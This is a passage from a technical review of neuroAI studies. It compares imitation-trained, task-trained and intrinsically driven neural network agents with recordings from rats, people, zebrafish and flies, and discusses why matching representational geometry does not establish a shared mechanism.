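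These synthetic data did not come from a network trained to perform a task. A network that responds correctly to the cue must represent it somewhere, though not necessarily in the layer that the researcher compares with the brain. The experiment shows that a high score is possible without the relevant variable, but not how often trained networks reach one that way. To check a particular network, a researcher can decode the task variables from its latent state and from the neurons. The researcher can also run the same optimisation on the recording to find out what score to expect before those variables appear in the synthetic data.

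## Models that imitate a subject, compared with that subject's brain activity

An imitation controller makes a simulated body copy an animal's movements, so each moment of the neural recording has a counterpart in the network.

*Deep neuroethology of a virtual rodent* (Merel, Aldarondo and colleagues, 2019) introduced the simulated body that later made such comparisons possible for rats. A single network learned to control this body in four tasks, including jumping over gaps and tapping a ball twice, 800 milliseconds apart. It learned from rewards alone, without examples of how rats move. Its stride frequency at a gallop matched that of real rats, but its exact movements did not. Using CKA, the researchers found that the layers nearest the motor output mainly reflected fast movements, while an earlier recurrent layer mainly reflected slower ones. They did not compare any layer with brain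 activity.

In *A virtual rodent predicts the structure of neural activity across behaviours*, Aldarondo, Merel and colleagues (2024) trained networks to make a simulated rodent body reproduce the movements of real rats, and compared the networks with neurons recorded from the same rats.

### From video to torques

Seven rats moved freely in a circular arena one metre across while six cameras filmed them. Electrodes recorded from either the motor cortex or the dorsolateral striatum. One implant yielded no neurons, which left three rats for each area. The researchers recorded 1,249 neurons in the striatum and 843 in the motor cortex over 607 hours.

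Software located 23 points on the rat's body in three dimensions, 50 times a second. A second program fitted a jointed skeleton to these points to estimate the angle of each joint. In the simulation, 38 actuators move the skeleton by applying torques, or turning forces.

Joint angles do not directly give the torques that produced them. Take a limb segment of mass m that swings on a joint, with its centre of mass at a distance l from the joint. When the segment is at an angle θ above the horizontal, giving it an upward angular acceleration α requires a torque of

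τ = Iα + mgl cos θ,

where I is its moment of inertia and g is the acceleration due to gravity. In a whole body, the torque at each joint also depends on the other joints and on contact with the floor. An inverse dynamics model finds the torques that will take the body from its current state to a desired one. A forward model does the reverse, predicting the next state from the current state and the motor command. According to Almani, Lazzari and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied sensorimotor control*, evidence suggests that the brain's forward models are mainly in the cerebellum, and that several areas, including the cerebellum and the motor cortex, may share the work of inverse models.

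Aldarondo and colleagues' network is an inverse dynamics model with an encoder and a decoder. The encoder receives the body's current state and, in most versions, the rat's next five recorded poses, which cover 100 milliseconds. It compresses these inputs into a bottleneck of 60 means and 60 standard deviations, which define 60 distributions. The network draws one random number from each distribution, and the decoder combines these numbers with the current state to produce the 38 torques.

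During reinforcement learning, one of the rewards for staying close to the rat is

r = exp(−100 ‖p − p_ref‖²),

where p and p_ref are the horizontal positions of the simulated and the real rat's centres of mass. If the positions are in metres, being 1 cm off earns 0.99 and being 10 cm off earns 0.37. Other terms reward matching joint velocities, the positions of the extremities and the orientation of the body, and a penalty discourages large forces.

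The networks trained on 847 five-second clips, about 70 minutes of behaviour, and then imitated the full 607 hours. When the simulated body strayed too far from the rat, the researchers reset it to the rat's pose and excluded the data around the reset. Networks with recurrent decoders imitated best, especially during slow movements.

### Predicting single neurons

Aldarondo and colleagues fitted encoding models to predict each neuron's spike count in 20-millisecond bins, and tested them on held-out four-second chunks. Each model used one set of predictors. Some came from the real rat's movements, such as joint angles, the positions of the tracked points, and the velocities of both. Others were the network's inputs, the activity of each of its layers, and forces inferred from the simulation. This analysis used 732 neurons in the striatum and 769 in the motor cortex.

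Posture was the best predictor among the movement features, but the network predicted the neurons better in both areas. The first layer of the decoder predicted them best. The network was at a slight disadvantage because it controlled an imperfect copy of the rat, while the movement features came from the rat itself. The other network architectures gave similar results.

Most of the neurons fired ahead of the movement. On average, their activity best matched the rat's posture about 200 milliseconds later, but it best matched the network's activity at nearly the same moment. A motor command should have this timing, but the network's design also contributes to it, because the encoder receives the rat's upcoming poses.

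The network's raw inputs also contain those poses, but they predicted the neurons' activity less well than the decoder did. The decoder's lead therefore does not come just from having the poses in the input. It could still come from mixing the inputs nonlinearly, which even a network with random weights would do. The published comparisons do not include an untrained network, so it is unclear how much of the lead depends on learning to control the body.

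### Comparing the geometry of behaviours

For RSA, the conditions were the rat's behaviours, such as walking, rearing and grooming, which a clustering algorithm had identified from the tracking data. Aldarondo and colleagues averaged the activity during each behaviour and calculated crossnobis distances between the averages. In both brain areas, the distances resembled the network's more than those of any movement feature. The size of this difference is uncertain because there were only three rats per area.

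They then asked whether networks that imitated better also matched the brain better. They averaged the RSA similarity over all of a network's layers and compared it with two measures of imitation. Each cell of the table gives one r² for each brain area.

| Measure of imitation | r², averaging over rats | r², treating each rat separately |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0.44 and 0.51 | 0.18 and 0.34 |
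| Average time between resets | 0.50 and 0.63 | 0.22 and 0.39 |

The averaged values correspond to correlations of about 0.66 to 0.79, so better imitators tended to match the brain better. Because the networks had broadly similar inputs, this is some evidence that learning the task matters. But the networks also differed in architecture, and a recurrent decoder both improves imitation and gives the network a memory of earlier states. That memory alone might make the network more like the brain. Comparing copies of one network saved at different stages of training would separate the two explanations.

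### Does the match point to inverse dynamics?

Aldarondo and colleagues say their results are consistent with both brain areas helping to implement inverse dynamics. To test alternatives, they trained a forward model and a forecasting model, which predicted the body's future states from one to five past states. Neither predicted the activity of single neurons more accurately than the inverse model, and both were worse at matching the distances between behaviours.

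However, the researchers trained the inverse model by reinforcement learning and the other two models by supervised learning, using examples that the best inverse model had generated. Aldarondo and colleagues acknowledge that reinforcement learning might have given the other two models different representations, and that a forward model working inside a larger controller might differ from the one they tested.

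A bigger problem, which they do not raise, is that only the inverse model receives the rat's upcoming poses. The forecasting model receives only past poses, and the forward model's only information about what comes next is the torques. Because most of the neurons fire before the movement, a network with information about the coming movement should predict their activity better, whatever it computes. A fairer comparison would use a model that receives the same 100 milliseconds of future movement but learns a different task, such as reconstructing that movement from a compressed version.

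Changing the simulated body tests more directly whether the physics matters, because the rat's movements stay the same while the required torques change. Aldarondo and colleagues trained networks to control bodies with between half and twice the normal mass. In a second experiment, they kept the total mass constant but varied the ratio of the head's mass to that of the rest of the body between half and twice its normal value. Many of these networks imitated the rat less well, and many of their layers predicted single neurons less well, but RSA similarity fell only occasionally.

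The head experiment is the more informative of the two. In the equation for a limb segment, doubling the mass m also doubles I, so the torque doubles. The same is true of the whole body, apart from effects such as joint stiffness and the penalty on force. A network could therefore control a rat of twice the mass largely by doubling its outputs, with little change to its internal geometry. If it matches the neurons less well, worse training is the likelier reason. A heavier head changes the balance of torques between joints, which doubling the outputs cannot fix. But the networks with altered heads also tended to imitate less well, which could explain their lower scores. Comparing networks that imitated equally well with the right and the wrong head would show the effect of the physics more clearly.

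Aldarondo and colleagues concede that some combination of measurable movement features should predict neural activity as well as their network does. They say the network is such a combination, because it turns the desired movements into torques through a learned nonlinear function. They value the network because it can physically produce the behaviour and because it directs attention to what a brain region does rather than what information it contains. These are good reasons to build such a model, but they do not show that the brain uses the same function. The encoding results suggest that a nonlinear transformation of the movement predicts neural activity better than the raw features do, but the study tested only a few of the possible transformations.

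They also note that activity consistent with inverse dynamics could support other processes, including motor learning. They cite a 2015 study by Kawai and colleagues, which found that rats need their motor cortex to learn a motor skill but not to perform it. If the motor cortex does contain an inverse model for such a skill, the rat must have another elsewhere.

### Variability in the network and the neurons

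The 60 standard deviations in the bottleneck determine how much noise the network adds at each moment. They differed enough between behaviours that a classifier could identify the behaviour from them alone. To find out whether this pattern helped the network, Aldarondo and colleagues altered it while keeping the total noise the same. In one test they spread the noise evenly over the 60 dimensions, and in another they reversed the order, so that the noisiest dimensions got the least noise. Both changes made imitation worse and resets more frequent.

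The network had therefore learned to put its noise where it least disrupted the current movement. This fits the minimal intervention principle, under which a good controller corrects only the errors that affect the task. Networks trained to have more noise did slightly worse, so the noise itself was not beneficial.

The researchers also compared this variability with that of the rats' neurons, measured as the variance of each neuron's spike counts over one second. Both kinds of variability differed between behaviours in similar ways. This is weaker evidence about the brain, because a neuron's spike count usually varies more when the neuron fires faster, and it also changes as a movement unfolds. The similarity in variability may therefore partly repeat the similarity in average activity. The researchers altered the noise only in the network, so the experiment does not show that rats depend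 on a similar pattern.

### Networks that imitate individual videogame players

Aldarondo and colleagues used the same networks to imitate all of the rats, so they could not test whether a model of one individual best predicts that individual's brain activity. Kemtur, Paugam and colleagues (2026) tested this in people in *Behavioral imitation with artificial neural networks leads to personalized models*. Four adults played *Shinobi III*, an action game from 1993, while an fMRI scanner recorded their brain activity for 5.4 to 7.2 hours each. Their styles differed, with one tending to walk and attack from a distance and another moving fast and fighting at close range.

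For each player, Kemtur and colleagues trained a network to predict the player's button presses from the images on the screen. The network had convolutional layers, which detect visual patterns, followed by recurrent layers. Seven buttons give 128 possible combinations, and the networks predicted the correct one 62% to 68% of the time in held-out sessions. The reported chance level of 0.8%, or one in 128, is too low a baseline because the players move right more often than they do anything else. Networks trained on a different player, which were correct about 35% of the time, are a better reference.

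Kemtur and colleagues then used ridge regression to predict activity in 444 brain regions from the network's layers, allowing six seconds for blood flow to respond. R² reached 0.35, and prediction was best in visual, sensorimotor and some frontoparietal regions. They could not calculate a noise ceiling because no two games unfold the same way.

| Control | Regions that the player's own network predicted significantly better |
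|---|---|
| Network trained on another player | 6%, 35%, 37% and 26% for the four players |
| The same architecture with random weights | About 40% on average |
| The images on the screen | About 85% on average |
| The player's button presses | About 85% on average |

The trained network had no significant advantage over one with random weights in about 60% of regions. Architecture and visual input may account for much of the prediction in those regions.

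Only the comparison with another player tests for individual differences. Kemtur and colleagues chose as the other player the person whose network best predicted the target player's button presses, which makes the test harder to pass. The amount of training data does not explain the result. The two players with the largest advantages, 35% and 37%, had 5.4 and 6.0 hours of data, and both were compared with a network trained on a player who had 7.2 hours.

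But each player's network had also learned from the scenes that this player's choices brought onto the screen, so it may have become better at representing those scenes as well as the player's decisions. Consistent with this, the advantage appeared in the visual cortex as well as in motor and somatosensory regions. A useful control would be a network trained on the same player's screen images with a different objective, such as predicting the next image. If it predicted activity in the visual cortex just as well but activity in the motor regions less well, the motor advantage would be more likely to come from imitating the player's actions.

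### Other species and other bodies

In *MIMIC-MJX*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) turned the virtual rodent's method into open-source software that runs on a single graphics processor. They applied it to models of a rat, a fruit fly, a stick insect, a worm and a mouse's forelimb. The worm and forelimb models have simulated muscles, and the others use torques.

Their simulated rat's median tracking error was about 7 mm. About 83% of its runs lasted more than two minutes without a reset, although the training clips were only five seconds long. Training on about 50 clips, or four minutes of behaviour, produced most of the improvement on new movements. It may therefore be practical to train a separate network for each rat and compare it with recordings of that rat's neurons, as Kemtur and colleagues did for individual people with fMRI.

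Zhang and colleagues examined the geometry of their networks' latent states but did not compare the networks with neural recordings. When the simulated fly walked, the state of the bottleneck went round a loop with each stride, and its position along a separate axis followed the fly's speed. In an earlier version of the paper, they ran the same analysis on the fly's joint angles and found the same structure, so the loop is present in the movement before any network learns to control it. If neurons in a walking fly traced a similar loop, that would not be evidence that they and the network control the legs in the same way.

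When Zhang and colleagues changed the mass of their simulated rat's head, during or after training, tracking error stayed close to normal. Networks trained with different head masses could therefore imitate the same rat about equally well. A researcher could also use the software to test whether the network trained with the correct mass still predicts the rat's neural activity best.

A network can imitate an animal accurately and still use different motor commands, because many combinations of torques or muscle forces produce the same movement. For example, tensing two opposing muscles equally stiffens a joint without turning it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their networks' commands may not be the animal's. The simulated body adds to the uncertainty. Wang-Chen and Ramdya (2026) point out in *The embodied brain* that modellers often leave properties such as actuator strength as free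 parameters because these properties are hard to measure.

Muscle recordings can help narrow down which networks might explain a movement. In *Massively Parallel Imitation Learning of Mouse Forelimb Musculoskeletal Reaching Dynamics*, Leonardis, Thanawalla and Park (2025) trained a network to reproduce a mouse's reaches with simulated muscles. When they limited the size of the network's commands, the simulated muscle activity predicted real muscle recordings better. A network that also matches muscle recordings would be a stronger candidate for comparison with the motor cortex than one chosen only for accurate movement.

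Almani and colleagues trained a network to move a muscle-driven model of a macaque arm so that it reproduced the cycling movements of real monkeys. The network's activity correlated strongly with the neural recordings, and it could also predict neural activity in conditions it had not been trained on. The researchers think constraints on the network during training probably helped. In later work they also used the neural recordings to build the model, so a match there is weaker evidence that imitating the movement is enough to produce brain-like activity.

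## Agents trained on a task or drive, compared with recordings

Aldarondo and colleagues trained their networks to copy rats, and Kemtur and colleagues trained theirs to copy players, so each network learned a good deal about its subjects' behaviour. Other researchers reward an agent for performing a task, or give it a drive they designed, without showing it what the animal did. If the agent's latent states still match the recordings, the match could come from a shared task but not from copied behaviour.

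### Rats and agents in an odour-sequence task

*Validating the Representational Space of Deep Reinforcement Learning Models of Behavior* (Bruch, McClure and colleagues, 2021) compares deep reinforcement learning agents trained on a task with recordings that Zhou and colleagues (2021) collected from nine rats. The neurons were in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region that some researchers think learns a map of the task an animal is performing. On each trial, a light came on, the rat put its nose into a port and smelled an odour, then chose whether to visit a well that sometimes held sugar water.

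Trials came in four fixed sequences of six, which gives 24 trial types. The table shows the odour at each position.

| Sequence | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1a | 1 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| S1b | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| S2a | 9 | 10 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 |
| S2b | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 |

Three of the sequences had the same pattern of rewards, but S2b reversed the outcomes at positions 4 and 5. Odour 14 therefore signalled a reward in one S2 sequence and no reward in the other. To respond correctly to it, a rat had to remember the first two odours in the sequence.

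Each set of 480 trials, called a problem, contained every trial type 20 times. The rats spent 15 days on one problem before moving to another with the same structure and 16 new odours. There were five problems, A to E, and most of the analysis uses the last day of each.

Bruch and colleagues trained their agents on a simplified version of the task with two steps per trial. At the first step, the agent receives the light signal and should go to the port. At the second, it receives an odour and should either visit the well or stay idle. It earns 1 for visiting the well on a rewarded trial, 0 for staying idle on an unrewarded trial, and −1 for any other response to an odour. Its inputs are the current signal and its previous action and reward. They pass through three layers to a final layer of 32 units, whose activity is the latent state. These 32 units also receive their own previous activity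 in the recurrent agent, but not in the memoryless agent.

The researchers combined the neurons of all nine rats into one population and kept the principal components that explained 80% of the variance. They also trained each type of agent 100 times, combined the 100 latent states and reduced them to 32 components. This compares one composite rat with one composite agent, so it can't show how much the rats differ from one another, or whether any single agent matches the neural data as well as all 100 combined.

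### Is the geometry similar?

For each trial type, the researchers averaged the 20 visits. They measured the distance between two averages, u and v, as

d = (1/π) arccos[u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)],

which is 0 if the vectors point the same way and 0.5 if they are at right angles. The score is the rank-based RSA correlation across the 276 pairs of trial types.

Position in the sequence largely determines the reward and affects both systems, so this score was bound to be high. Bruch and colleagues therefore used a null test that preserved position. In each of 100,000 shuffles, they randomly reassigned the four sequence labels within every position, so that a trial from position 3 of S1a might be labelled as position 3 of S2b. The real score exceeds the shuffled ones only if the match also depends on which sequence a trial belongs to.

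For the recurrent agent, no shuffle reached the real score in any of the five problems. This gives p = 0.00001, the lowest value possible with 100,000 shuffles.

However, a system could pass this test without remembering anything. The third trials of S1a and S1b have the same odour, and the third trial of S2a has a different one. Any system that responds to odours will tend to place the S1a and S1b trials close together and the S2a trial further away, and the shuffles destroy this pattern. The study did not include an untrained recurrent network, which would have shown how much of the match comes from the odours alone. The memoryless agent is a partial substitute because it receives the same odours.

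### Do shared factors drive the similarity?

Bruch and colleagues next used canonical correlation analysis to test whether the two systems have underlying factors in common. They illustrate why matching distances are not enough with a rotated copy of a system. Such a copy would also pass this test, because canonical correlation analysis is unaffected by rotation. The test is more informative when the distances match only roughly, because it shows whether the activity the systems share is enough to reproduce the rats' distances.

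The researchers split the rats' visits into two halves. They used one half and the agent's latent states to find a shared ten-dimensional space, then projected the other half into it. For the projected half, they computed one dissimilarity matrix from the original activity and another from the ten shared dimensions, and correlated the two. They then swapped the halves and averaged the results. As a null test, they repeated the procedure with the agent's sequence labels shuffled. This test matters because the method returns ten dimensions even for unrelated systems.

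The recurrent agent again reached p = 0.00001 in all five problems. The memoryless agent's p-values were much less consistent:

| Problem | Distances match the rats' | Shared factors reproduce the rats' distances |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.020 | 0.0002 |
| B | 0.19 | 0.94 |
| C | 0.008 | 0.033 |
| D | 0.058 | 0.997 |
| E | 0.0017 | 0.0016 |

Bruch and colleagues conclude that the memoryless agent's match is not significant for most problems. They mark only two values in each column as significant, which fits a threshold of 0.05 divided by the five problems. Without that correction, three in each column would be significant. The direct comparison is clearer, because the factors shared with the recurrent agent reproduced the rats' distances significantly better than those shared with the memoryless agent in every problem.

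### Do the shared factors carry the same information?

For the last question, the researchers trained a decoder to predict the correct action from the agent's latent states in two problems and tested it on the rats' activity in the other three. They first aligned all five datasets in a ten-dimensional space, using 19 of the 20 visits to each trial type. For each held-out visit, the decoder predicted the most common correct action among the five nearest training states.

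The alignment makes decoding easier than it sounds, because it pairs the rats' trials with the agent's by trial type. The memoryless agent went through the same alignment, and its decoder was significantly less accurate than the recurrent agent's. That difference is better evidence than either decoder's accuracy alone.

The first three factors that the rats shared with the recurrent agent tracked the trial's value, whether its odour was unique to one sequence, and the alternation between positions. Of the factors the rats shared with the memoryless agent, the first tracked value except where S2b reverses the rewards, and the second had no obvious meaning.

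Accuracy rose as the rats and the recurrent agent gained experience, and Bruch and colleagues infer that their representations develop in a similarly gradual way. But they tested each stage of the agent's training on recordings from the corresponding day, and a decoder trained only on the rats' activity also improved over those days, so some of the rise could come from the rats alone. Testing the fully trained agent on each day's recordings would show how much of it does.

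### What removing memory shows

When the memoryless agent receives odour 14, its only other inputs are its action and reward from the light step. These are the same in S2a and S2b, so it cannot distinguish the rewarded trial from the unrewarded one. Visiting the well earns 1 or −1 equally often, averaging 0, while staying idle earns −1 or 0, averaging −0.5. The agent's best policy is therefore to visit the well every time, which is wrong on one trial type at position 4 and another at position 5. This agrees with the paper, in which removing memory affected behaviour on two of the 24 trial types.

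The result is good evidence that orbitofrontal activity reflects the history of the sequence as well as the current odour. It does not show that recurrent connections in the orbitofrontal cortex store that history, because the information could arrive from another region. A memoryless agent given the last five odours as extra inputs would have the same information for this task as the recurrent agent. If it matched the rats equally well, the study would be evidence about what the region encodes but not about its wiring.

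The comparison was also between an agent that can solve the task and one that can't, so behaviour alone would have been enough to reject the memoryless agent. Bruch and colleagues argue that researchers should examine latent states because different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. A harder test of their procedure would therefore compare two agents that respond correctly to all 24 trial types.

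### A drive that makes an agent give up

In *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents*, Keller and colleagues (2025) studied behaviour that the experimenter does not reward. They trained their agent without behavioural or neural data, using an intrinsic drive, a reward that the agent computes from its own predictions. They compared the agent with Mu and colleagues' (2019) recordings of neurons and glial cells from across the brains of larval zebrafish.

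In that experiment, the experimenters held each fish's head still above a striped pattern that drifted like the bed of a stream. Normally the fish's attempts to swim moved the pattern. When the experimenters broke this link, the fish struggled, went passive for a while and then tried again. Tiredness probably doesn't explain why they gave up. According to a figure caption from the experiments, available on the zebrafish research database ZFIN, fish were passive more often when the pattern moved faster or when each swim moved it less.

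*Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents (Reece Keller)*, Hadi's (2026) write-up of a talk by Keller, summarises the circuit behind this behaviour. Noradrenergic neurons fire when swimming fails. Astrocytes, a type of glial cell, accumulate calcium in response, and once it reaches a threshold, other neurons silence the motor system.

The agent controls a simulated swimmer with five linked segments, using images and the state of its joints. It first swims freely, with a reward for reaching a target ahead of it against the current, and learns to predict what it will observe next. The researchers then freeze this "old" world model and fix the swimmer's head in place, so that swimming no longer changes what it observes. There the agent learns a new world model from scratch. The mismatch εₜ is the squared difference between the two models' predictions. The drive, called 3M-Progress, compares it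 with a running average:

ε̂ₜ = (1 − γ)ε̂ₜ₋₁ + γεₜ,

rₜ = |ε̂ₜ − εₜ|.

The agent also pays a cost for exerting force, which encourages it to try resting.

Suppose that the mismatch is 1 while the agent swims, because the old model predicts that the scene will move, and 0 while it rests, and that the average moves 1% of the way towards the current mismatch at each step. An agent that starts to swim after a long rest gets a reward of 0.99 on the first step but only 0.37 after 100 steps, because the average has risen to 0.63. If it then stops, the reward jumps to 0.63 and starts to fall again. Since the reward falls over time in either state, the agent does best by alternating between them.

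This example gives the old average a weight of 0.99. Keller and colleagues also set γ to 0.99, but their formula applies that weight to the current mismatch, so the average would catch up with the mismatch almost at once. They probably meant to give the old average the weight of 0.99, because they compare the average to the slow build-up of calcium in astrocytes.

Keller and colleagues reason that a network which learns the value of states under this drive needs units that act like the noradrenergic neurons and like the astrocytes. In the trained agent, the first principal component resembles the activity of the noradrenergic neurons, and the second ramps up like the astrocytes' calcium. Hadi argues that any resemblance is informative because the agent never trained on neural data, but the drive already contains a mismatch signal and a leaky accumulator, the two main parts of the circuit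 that Mu and colleagues had described. Finding both in the agent's latent state shows that the network learned what its reward required, but it is not independent evidence that the fish's brain computes this reward.

### Rival drives and controls

Keller and colleagues trained agents with other drives and added several controls.

| Drive or control | What it does |
|---|---|
| Intrinsic curiosity module (ICM) | Rewards events that the world model predicts badly |
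| Random network distillation | Rewards observations for which a network cannot yet predict the output of a fixed random network |
| Disagreement | Rewards events on which three world models give different predictions |
| γ-progress | Rewards changes in the world model, measured against a slowly updated copy |
| Maximum entropy | Rewards varied actions |
| Energy cost | Penalises force |
| Untrained agent | Has the same architecture with random weights |
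| Average response | Uses one fish's average neuron and average astrocyte to predict another fish's cells |
| Gaussian process | Fits a smooth function to each cell type's responses |
| Circuit controller | Follows hand-written equations for Mu and colleagues' account |
| Random walk | Adds an independent random step each time |

The agent with 3M-Progress was switching regularly between swimming and passivity by 10 million training steps, whereas the agents with other intrinsic drives settled into swimming or resting permanently. This difference in behaviour is a substantial result, and it doesn't depend on any measure of neural similarity.

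To compare the agents with the brain, the researchers averaged the activity of each cell and model unit around moments when the fish or agent switched between states. Their main scores are for the switch from swimming to passivity. They paired every neuron and astrocyte with the single model unit whose average activity correlated best with its own, then corrected the correlations for noise. The same method gave nearly 100% agreement between fish. The 3M-Progress agent came close to this ceiling, so Keller and colleagues say it passes the NeuroAI Turing test on these data.

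They report that it did much better than the other drives and the controls, though they show most of the scores only in a plot. According to Hadi, ICM still predicted about 60% of the neural variance, even though its behaviour was wrong. Keller concluded in the talk that neural scores are ambiguous unless the model also behaves like the animal.

### How many different curves are there to match?

Keller and colleagues call their one-to-one matching stringent because it does not allow weighted sums of units. But it is looser than the one-to-one matching that reorders units, because any number of cells can be matched to the same unit, and units that resemble no cell do not lower the score.

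Averaging also makes a good match easier. Hadi notes that two principal components capture nearly all the variance in the fish's brain activity during this behaviour, and Keller agreed that this helps models reach the ceiling. Suppose every cell's curve is a weighted sum of the same two uncorrelated curves. Each cell then corresponds to a direction on a circle, and the correlation between two cells is the cosine of the angle between them. If eight model units are spaced evenly round the circle, every cell is within 22.5 degrees of a unit, so its correlation with the nearest unit is at least 0.92. The average is 0.97 if the cells are evenly spread. A few dozen units that mix two slow signals in different proportions could therefore score close to 100%, provided the signals rise and fall roughly as the fish's do.

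The study's controls rule out the simplest version of this worry, that all the neurons follow one curve and all the astrocytes another. If they did, the average response from a second fish would have scored as well as the agent, but it scored lower. However, this control has only one curve for each cell type, and the researchers also fitted only one Gaussian process per cell type. The agent has a separate curve for every unit, and the score uses the best of them, so its lead over these two controls could come from having more curves to choose from.

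The circuit controller's result supports the same conclusion. The controller contains the failed-swimming signal, the accumulator and the threshold that supposedly explain the fish's behaviour, yet it scored lower than the agent. This may be because the controller is too crude, since it switches swimming fully on or off, or because it has only a few variables and the score favours systems with many.

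The untrained agent has as many units as the trained one but scores lower, so having many units to choose from is not enough to produce the trained agent's score. However, an agent with random weights would not be expected to alternate between long periods of swimming and rest, and an average around its switches may contain no slow curve to match. The same problem affects agents with the rival drives. Those that hardly ever give up have few or no switches to average, so their neural scores partly reflect the same difference from fish already found in their behaviour.

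A useful further control would be to mix another fish's two main components in random proportions, making as many curves as the agent has units, and score these mixtures in the same way. If they reached the ceiling, any system with those two signals could reach it too. A second control would feed the 3M-Progress agent's observations and actions to the rival networks, so that every network went through the same switches, and then compare their latent states with the fish recordings.

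The neural result shows that the agent's latent state contains slow signals like the main ones in the fish's brain when it gives up. In Carnegie Mellon University's *What a Virtual Zebrafish Can Teach Us About Autonomous AI*, a student in the university's neuroscience and robotics institutes makes a stronger claim, that the drive "predicts whole-brain activity at single-cell resolution". The score covers individual cells, but only their average activity curves around a switch. Predicting when a particular fish will give up, or how its cells' activity varies from one attempt to the next, would be much harder.

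### A larger repertoire in flies

In a follow-up, *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents*, Kutscher, Keller and colleagues (2026) note that the zebrafish study covered only two coarse behavioural states. They gave a simulated fruit fly seven actions, including grooming and turns of different sharpness, and trained it with 20 intrinsic drives. The recordings came from flies walking on a ball in the dark. In one brain region, the difference in activity between the two sides weakly predicted which way the fly would turn 8 to 15 seconds later.

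This is harder to match than an average curve, because the latent state has to carry information about an individual turn well before it happens. Several of the agents developed such a signal. DIAYN, a drive that rewards an agent for learning distinct behaviours that an observer could tell apart by looking at what the agent senses, gave the best overall match. Its behaviours also varied in their bias towards left or right turns, much as the flies did.

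Kutscher and colleagues found that average behaviour was not enough to choose between the drives, because some agents matched the flies' average turning bias but lacked the early signal. Comparing latent states therefore helped to distinguish agents whose average behaviour was similar, which neither the odour study nor the zebrafish study had done. But with 20 drives and only nine flies in the comparison of turning, the lead of the best drive, DIAYN, may be partly due to chance. Choosing DIAYN in advance and testing it on new flies would show whether the lead holds.

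## Why matching geometry does not establish a shared mechanism

Kutscher and colleagues used latent states to choose between drives that had produced similar behaviour. Concluding from a good match that an agent and a brain work in the same way is a stronger inference, and the match alone does not justify it. Even in networks simple enough to analyse exactly, the same mechanism can produce more than one geometry, and different mechanisms can produce the same one.

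### The same output from different geometries

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, studied a linear network with one hidden layer. The network multiplies an input x by a table of weights W₁ to produce its latent state h, then multiplies h by a second table W₂ to produce its output y:

h = W₁x, y = W₂h.

For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged for every input, because W₂Q⁻¹QW₁x = W₂W₁x. But the latent state changes from h = W₁x to Qh.

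Suppose two hidden units copy two inputs, and Q = diag(3, 1), which triples the activity of the first unit. The table shows the cosine of the angle between pairs of latent states.

| Pair of inputs | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (1, 1) | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| (0, 1) and (1, 1) | 0.71 | 0.32 |

At first, the latent state for (1, 1) points midway between the other two. Afterwards, it points almost the same way as the state for (1, 0). A researcher who saw only the latent states might conclude that the network now treats (1, 1) as a variety of (1, 0), although its outputs have not changed.

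Behaviour-fitted models have the same freedom. Braun and colleagues worked out every set of weights with which this linear network can solve a given task as well as possible. Besides stretching its latent states, the network can carry irrelevant inputs in its hidden layer, as long as W₂ keeps them from affecting the output. The researchers distinguish four types of solution by what is minimised in addition to the error. Here X is the table of all the training inputs, one per column.

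| Type of solution | What it also minimises | Geometry of the latent states |
|---|---|---|
| General linear | Nothing | Almost arbitrary |
| Least-squares | The overall map, ‖W₂W₁‖² | Almost arbitrary |
| Minimum representation-norm | Hidden activity and readout weights, ‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖² | One arrangement, apart from rotations and reflections |
| Minimum weight-norm | All the weights, ‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖² | One arrangement, apart from rotations and reflections |

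To show how loose the first two types are, the researchers found a solution to a task linking items to their places in a hierarchy, in which the latent states form the outline of an elephant. They also took a nonlinear network trained to classify handwritten digits and rearranged its hidden activity for 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants, without changing the class it gave to any training image.

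In the other two types, the training data fully determine the similarities between latent states, so Braun and colleagues call their representations task-specific. In the hierarchy task, the minimum representation-norm solution placed items close together if they were close in the hierarchy. The minimum weight-norm solution mixed the hierarchy with the similarities among the inputs. Two networks can therefore compute the same function and still get an imperfect RSA score, because one minimises the norm of its weights and the other minimises the norm of its representations.

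Because many solutions can be equally good, a system's latent states can also change over time without changing its behaviour. When researchers let a network move between such solutions, a decoder trained on its original latent states soon failed, although the network's outputs had not changed. Neural responses in several species drift similarly while behaviour stays stable. If a model matches a mouse's hippocampus one week but not the next, the mouse may still be doing the same computation.

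### The same geometry with different outputs

Conversely, two networks can have identical hidden layers and still do different things. If we copy the input weights W₁ from one network into a second and train only the second network's output weights W₂ on a new task, the hidden layers stay identical and every similarity score between them is perfect. The scores correctly reflect the shared first stage, but they don't measure how each network uses the result.

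Braun and colleagues simulated networks that computed either the same function or different ones, and used linear regression to predict one network's hidden layer from another's. On average, R² was only slightly higher when the functions were the same, and it depended more on the type of solution. Hidden layers with almost arbitrary geometry predicted those with task-specific geometry well, because they also carried the irrelevant inputs. Prediction in the other direction was poor, even when both networks computed the same function.

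A task-specific geometry does not identify the function a network computes either. In both minimum-norm types, the geometry depends on how similar the required outputs are to one another, but not on what those outputs are. If one network signals "left" for the first of two odours and "right" for the second, and another does the opposite, their hidden layers can have exactly the same geometry even though the networks respond differently to both odours.

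### How noise can narrow the choice

If geometry is so free, it is puzzling that trained networks and brains resemble each other as often as they do. Braun and colleagues looked for a pressure that would favour task-specific geometry, and ruled out two plausible candidates. One is the need to do well on new data, which a network can meet with almost any hidden geometry. The other is noise in the inputs. If each input has independent noise of variance σ², the expected error rises by

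(σ²/2)‖W₂W₁‖².

This depends only on the product W₂W₁, which Q leaves unchanged.

Noise in the weights is different. With suitably scaled noise in both tables and P training inputs, the expected error is

(‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖²) / 2P

plus a constant. Errors in W₂ do more damage when hidden activity is large, because the network multiplies the two, and errors in W₁ do more damage when the readout weights are large. The solutions that best withstand this noise are exactly the minimum representation-norm ones, whose geometry is task-specific.

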